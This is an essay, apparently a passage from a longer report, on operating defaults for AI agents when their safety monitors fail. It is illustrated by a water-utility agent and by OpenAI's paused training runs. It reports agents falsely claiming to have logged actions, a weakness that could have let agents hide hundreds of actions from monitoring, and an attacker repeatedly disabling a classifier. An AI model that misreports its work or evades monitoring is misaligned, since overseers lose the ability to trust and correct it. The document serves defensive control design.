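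A safety case can also create false confidence. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died, an independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it largely assumed the aircraft was already safe. A developer's staff could make the same mistake if they write the safety case after deciding to train the model. OpenAI's September run had a safety case, but the central assumption in that case, about internet access, was wrong.

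OpenAI calls these cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity. The guidelines also cover only RL training, so they wouldn't have applied to the internal use that OpenAI paused earlier in the year. Other rules now partly cover internal use. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before wider internal use, and by November it required a safety review before any model could advance to the next stage.

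### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

Different people should decide when to stop a run and when to restart it. The person on call should be able to stop a run without asking anyone, because delay is dangerous when an alarm sounds. A restart can wait, and the team whose project is on hold has an obvious interest in resuming it. Under OpenAI's November arrangements, its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of its foundation's board. This wording allows a restart that neither body has examined. Requiring the advisory group's agreement to restart would be safer whenever a pause followed an escape or a monitoring failure.

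In all of these cases, the company that wanted to resume also decided when it could. Outside evaluators had some access but could not delay a restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, and by then training had been running again for three weeks.

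Evaluators with enough access could also repeat an attack after a repair, replay an incident the designers had never seen, or trigger a practice alert and time the response. They could compare a list of all running workloads with a list of those being monitored. In July, this comparison might have exposed the gap at OpenAI without anyone having to judge how the models would behave.

Rules shared between companies would need the same kind of verification. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI argues that this would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, since it had paused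 its own work without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

The proposal does not settle how it would be enforced, and the metric it suggests is hard to check. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't confirm them. If a developer could resume training based on such a figure, everyone else would have to trust that the figure was accurate.

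## A worked set of defaults for one AI deployment

Most organisations that need operating defaults use an AI agent that someone else built, and they can write their rules before anything goes wrong. Suppose a water utility has an agent that reads pressure and flow sensors, drafts maintenance orders for repair crews and buys small spare parts. The agent can also propose changes to pump settings, but only an operator in the control room can make them. The utility and all its figures are illustrative.

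The agent could do harm by sending a crew to close the wrong valve, wasting money on parts, or proposing a bad pump setting that a busy operator accepts. In its safe state, it is read-only. It can display sensor readings and point out unusual ones, but it can't issue orders, buy anything or propose settings. This state is acceptable only because staff can still do those jobs themselves.

The pumps also need protection that doesn't depend on the agent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for critical local safeguards to remain available when central monitoring or remote services fail. Each pump's own controller therefore enforces pressure limits, and low-pressure alarms go straight to the control room.

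### How the utility recognises a failure

| Instrument | What it does | Sign that it has failed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | Checks every order, purchase and proposal before the agent can send it | No verdict within 10 seconds, or a wrong verdict on one of the test actions that software submits every hour |
| Activity log with alerts | Records what the agent did and why, and alerts staff to unusual patterns | An error message from the log server |
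| Human reviewer on shift | Reads every pump proposal and every purchase above $250 | No reply within 15 minutes, or approval of a bad proposal that a colleague planted as a test |
| Quarterly evaluation, repeated after each model update | Tests the agent on past and invented incidents | The last result is more than three months old, or the running model is not the one that staff tested |

The software around the agent writes the log, because the agent's account isn't reliable enough. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports that agents built on leading models sometimes claimed to have logged or updated something without using the tool needed to do it. The study covered 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and programming. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing tool, but anyone with a record of the tool calls can check this kind of finding.

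To detect a model update, the utility can adapt a suggestion in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) and store a hash of the agent's definition. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the agent's instructions or tools. Software recalculates it before each task and blocks the task if it has changed. This won't reveal a change the model's supplier makes on its own servers, so the contract should require notice of every update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also proposes that software check before a task that monitoring and a fallback are available, which makes the agent less likely to start a job it has to abandon halfway.

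### An outage time from a monthly risk budget

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes that an organisation set a risk budget for all its agents, a limit on the expected number of tasks that end in a rule violation. The utility can apply the same idea to outages.

Suppose the agent drafts 40 maintenance orders a day and 1 in 400 would do serious harm, an average of 0.1 harmful orders a day. The classifier stops 90 per cent of them, so 0.01 a day get through. When the classifier is down, the reviewer reads every order instead. If the reviewer stops only about one harmful order in seven, a rate based on the testers in Anthropic's approval study, about 0.086 a day get through, 0.076 more than usual.

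The utility decides that outages may add at most 0.1 harmful orders in any 30 days, or roughly one every ten months. It allots 0.06 of this to the classifier and keeps the rest for other outages and for overrides. The longest permitted classifier outage is therefore

0.06 / 0.076 = 0.79 days, or about 19 hours,

which the utility rounds down to 18.

The 18 hours are a total for any 30-day period, so separate outages share the same allowance. If tests showed that the utility's reviewers stop half of the harmful orders, the limit could rise to 36 hours. If harmful orders were ten times as common as the utility thinks, the limit should be less than two hours. The utility should therefore treat 18 hours as provisional until it has checked several months of orders.

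The reviewer also needs an extra 3 hours and 20 minutes a day to review 40 orders at five minutes each, which is manageable if the utility spreads the work over three shifts.

### A cap on unreviewed purchases

Because the reviewer will be busy with orders while the classifier is down, the first draft of the rules lets the agent keep buying parts that cost up to $250 each with no review at all. The utility could tolerate losing $3,000 in this way. Delivery and return charges can add a fifth to the price of a useless part. The purchasing system adds a purchase to the running total only when the supplier confirms it, and up to four purchases may be awaiting confirmation when the total reaches the cap. The cap C must therefore satisfy

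1.2 × (C + 4 × $250) = $3,000,

which gives C = $1,500. If the system counted each purchase as soon as the agent placed it, the cap could be $2,500 for the same maximum loss.

The calculation assumes that a bad purchase costs only money. A bad purchase of water treatment chemicals could do other harm, so the agent may never buy them without review. A cap also limits the damage from honest mistakes. Dai and colleagues cite budget caps as a way to prevent panic ordering when AI agents manage simulated supply chains. They also suggest falling back on a simple stock rule. For common parts, the utility could have its purchasing system reorder up to a fixed number.

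### The first draft of the defaults

All figures in the table are illustrative. Only the 18 hours and the $1,500 come from calculations, and the other figures are judgements.

| Condition | Immediate restriction | Compensatory measure | Allowed outage time | Next step if the time expires | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier unavailable | No pump proposals, and purchases only up to $250 each and $1,500 per outage | Reviewer reads every maintenance order | 18 hours in any 30 days | Read-only | Correct verdicts on 20 test actions, then 30 minutes without a fault |
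| Log unavailable | No purchases | Reviewer records each order and proposal by hand | 24 hours | Read-only | The log records a test action, and staff have filled the gap |
| Reviewer unavailable | No pump proposals, and no purchases above $250 | Control-room supervisor handles urgent requests without the agent | 4 hours | Read-only | A qualified reviewer signs on and reads the waiting requests |
| Evaluation overdue | No purchases | Reviewer reads 10 orders a day | 14 days | Read-only | The agent passes the evaluation |
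| Model updated but not evaluated | Return to the previous version, or, if that fails, no purchases or pump proposals | Reviewer reads every order | 3 days | Read-only | The new version passes the evaluation |
| Two or more instruments unavailable | Read-only | Staff write orders and buy parts themselves | 8 hours | Switch the agent off | Each instrument meets its own restart condition |

Any failure that the table doesn't cover also puts the agent in read-only mode. As with a nuclear plant's completion times, staff must take the next step when the time runs out, even if the repair is nearly finished.

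When no reviewer is available, the system has to treat a request for approval as refused. When Qin and colleagues removed the human-approval step from their simulated robot system, every high-risk request that lacked approval went ahead, whereas the full system blocked them all. The approvals were also simulated, so the experiment tested the approval requirement but not human reviewers' judgement.

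The rule for two lost instruments is strict because one fault may have caused both losses and could have damaged something else. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of an app for reducing cannabis use. The decision-making algorithm and the system that delivered its messages ran on one machine and competed for memory until both crashed. The utility should run its classifier and log on separate machines, but they may still share a network or a power supply.

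*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) warns that rolling back to an older model after an update can fail because of corrupted data or mismatched software. The utility should therefore practise a rollback before accepting an update. It should still run the evaluation when the supplier reports a higher average benchmark score, because the new version may be worse at reading this utility's sensors.

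### A burst pipe during a ten-minute classifier outage

A main bursts just after the classifier fails, releasing 100 litres of water every second. The control room's own alarm sounds, so the operators know something is wrong. The agent has compared readings across the network and could propose lower pump speeds for the affected area, but the draft rules hold the proposal back.

The restriction also lasts longer than the fault, because the classifier recovers after 10 minutes but the restart condition requires another 30 without a problem. If the operators needed the agent's help to find the right setting, the loss would be up to 240,000 litres instead of 60,000. Qin and colleagues also chose to fail closed, and acknowledge that this could cause failures in time-critical operations.

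Showing the operators every unchecked proposal would be a poor solution, because if they reduce the pressure too far, dirty groundwater can enter the broken pipe and firefighters may lose their supply. *Governed Capability Evolution* recommends "fail-restrict or fail-review" behaviour over silently failing open when uncertainty is high, and the utility can both restrict and review here.

Under the revised rule, an operator must confirm the burst on a gauge that the agent doesn't use. The agent may then propose only settings that engineers have approved in advance for that area, and the screen marks each one as unchecked. The screen also shows the current pressures, the suspected location, the agent's limitations and the time left before a storage tank runs low. The operator still makes the decision. Once the classifier passes its 20 test actions, normal pump proposals can resume immediately,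 but purchases must still wait the full 30 minutes.

### A log that records nothing for two days

The log server is running and returns no errors, but it has saved nothing since Monday morning because its disk is full. An engineer notices on Wednesday. The draft rule had no effect because it relied on an error message, and the lack of alerts looked like two days without incidents.

In that time, the agent has issued about 80 maintenance orders. The maintenance system still has copies of the orders, but the utility has lost the record of which readings the agent used and what the classifier decided. The sensor database may not help, since it replaces estimated readings with corrected ones when they arrive. Ghosh and colleagues describe this problem in a trial of an app that encouraged physical activity. Its algorithm sometimes used estimated step counts that nobody logged, and the real counts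 later overwrote them, so the researchers couldn't reconstruct some of its decisions.

Every 15 minutes, the utility's software also records a harmless test event that should trigger an alert on a separate system. If the alert doesn't arrive within five minutes, the utility treats the log as unavailable. The test covers every step from recording to alerting.

The utility also changes the starting point of the 24 hours. Under the draft, they would start on Wednesday, when the engineer noticed the fault, so the agent could run for a third day without a log. Under the revised rule, they start at the last successful test, so they have already run out by Wednesday and the agent goes into read-only mode at once. Before ending read-only mode, staff compare the orders and purchases with the crews' and suppliers' own records, rather than asking the agent to write the missing entries from memory.

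### An attacker who keeps disabling the classifier

An attacker has taken over a supplier's account and can send false notices that parts are running low. The attacker also floods the classifier with requests, shutting it down for ten minutes at a time. Each outage opens a new $1,500 allowance under the draft rules, so five outages could cost the utility $7,500. The 18-hour limit offers little protection because it allows 108 such outages in 30 days.

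The risk calculation also no longer holds. It assumed that 1 order in 400 is harmful whether or not the classifier is working, but an attacker can send the worst orders during the outages.

The utility makes three changes:

1. Orders and purchases wait for the first hour of any classifier outage. If the classifier returns within the hour, it checks them before they go out, so a ten-minute attack achieves nothing. Staff write any urgent orders themselves.
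2. The $1,500 cap applies to any 30 days instead of to each outage.
3. After a third unexplained outage in a week, the agent stays in read-only mode until security staff have found the cause.

Automatic repairs could hide the pattern from staff. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises limiting repeated recovery attempts by robots. The utility likewise lets software restart the classifier only twice before calling an engineer.

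Under these rules, the attacker can put the agent in read-only mode by causing three short outages. Staff would then have to write the orders themselves, which at 15 minutes each would add ten hours of work a day. The utility can manage that for some weeks, and it is much better than letting the attacker choose when the agent works unchecked.

An attacker might also try to exploit the new exception for burst pipes by faking a pressure drop while the classifier is down. One false reading isn't enough, because an operator has to confirm the burst on a separate gauge. Even faking both readings would only make the system show the operator a setting that the engineers had already approved.

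### Who may override the defaults

Anyone on shift may restrict the agent further at any time without asking permission. Loosening a restriction is riskier, and *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues against allowing it at all while a system is running. The paper opposes "break-glass" mechanisms, emergency overrides that let an operator relax the rules on demand, and favours designs in which the controls can only become tighter.

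That position suits this utility better than it would suit many companies. When the rules prevent the agent from buying a valve, an employee can buy it, and when they hold back a pump proposal, an operator can change the pump. The staff can usually get the work done without giving the agent more freedom.

After a storm, crews may need more maintenance orders than the staff can write, so the utility permits one kind of override. If the classifier has used up its 18 hours, the duty manager may let the agent keep drafting orders for four more hours, provided that the reviewer reads each one and a security engineer has ruled out an attack as far as possible. The maintenance planner can't approve the override, because the planner is under the most pressure to clear the backlog.

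Software ends the override after four hours, so nobody has to remember to end it. A different manager must approve a second override, and a third is not allowed in the same 30 days. Two overrides add about 0.025 expected harmful orders, which fits within the 0.04 that the utility held back from the classifier's share of the risk budget.

Nobody may override the purchase cap, the rule for two lost instruments or the restrictions on an unevaluated model. If any other default is overridden, someone who didn't approve the override reviews it within a week. If the utility needs an override most months, it should buy a more reliable classifier or hire another person to write orders.

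### Rehearsing the outages

The utility can't know whether these rules work until it has switched something off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends deliberately introducing faults such as delayed responses, corrupted outputs and contradictory results from tools. The tester then checks whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

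The utility runs such tests every night on a copy of the system that can't reach real suppliers or crews. The tests include losing two instruments together, letting an outage time expire and letting an override run out. After 300 successes in a row, the utility could be 95 per cent confident that the software's failure rate in applying the tested rules is below 1 per cent for faults like those in the tests.

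Staff need a different rehearsal, in which a manager switches off the real classifier for two hours on a calm day each month and they follow the rules. The two hours count towards the monthly 18 hours, which stops the utility from treating drills as free of risk. Some drills should be unannounced and at night, when fewer people are available. Twelve successful drills in a year would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, so the drills are mainly useful for practice and finding faults, not for proving that the staff will always cope.

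Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the reviewers. The utility can pick a finished job and ask a reviewer to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agent used and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who can't do this with a complete log is unlikely to manage when the log is down. Reid and colleagues also advise reserving some decisions for people so that staff keep their skills. The utility's staff therefore write 4 of each day's 44 orders without the agent, which also gives them practice for read-only operation.

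### What published proposals leave open

Several published designs for controlling agents contain parts of these defaults. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes responses that range from slowing an agent's tool calls to pausing it, isolating it from sensitive resources and shutting it down permanently. It also includes a read-only or search-only mode, but the agent enters this mode when monitoring detects unsafe or unusual behaviour. If the monitor is down, it detects nothing, so the fallback wouldn't start. The utility avoids this gap by also treating a missing verdict or a missing test alert as a trigger.

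Khan and colleagues also propose targets for how quickly and reliably someone can stop an agent. In their hospital example, the target is to halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A hospital would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it meets this target. The target is useful while the stopping mechanism works, but it doesn't determine how long the agent may run without that mechanism.

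*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls failing closed the only acceptable default for a lost monitor where regulation requires guarantees about an agent's behaviour, and it recommends that timeouts block the action. It doesn't settle how to set the risk budget or which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. Its example software scores each action for severity, not for a tested probability of a violation, so adding up the scores wouldn't show how much of the budget an agent had used. The utility has to measure error rates instead. When the budget runs out, the utility usually stops purchases before maintenance orders, because staff can easily buy a part but need much of a day to write 40 orders.

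The system Dai and colleagues describe comes closest to the utility's table. When a warning signal crosses a threshold, the system narrows what the agent may do. If the problem persists, it switches to a cautious policy, and eventually a person with the right authority has to approve each commitment. Operators set the thresholds by weighing missed problems against false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload.

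A general framework can reasonably leave out the numbers, since a limit of 18 hours would make no sense for a hospital or a bank. But it could still require each operator to state an outage time for every instrument, explain the calculation or judgement behind it, and specify the test that ends the restriction. Without those entries, a company could adopt any of these designs and still have no instructions for the person on shift when the classifier has been down for six hours.
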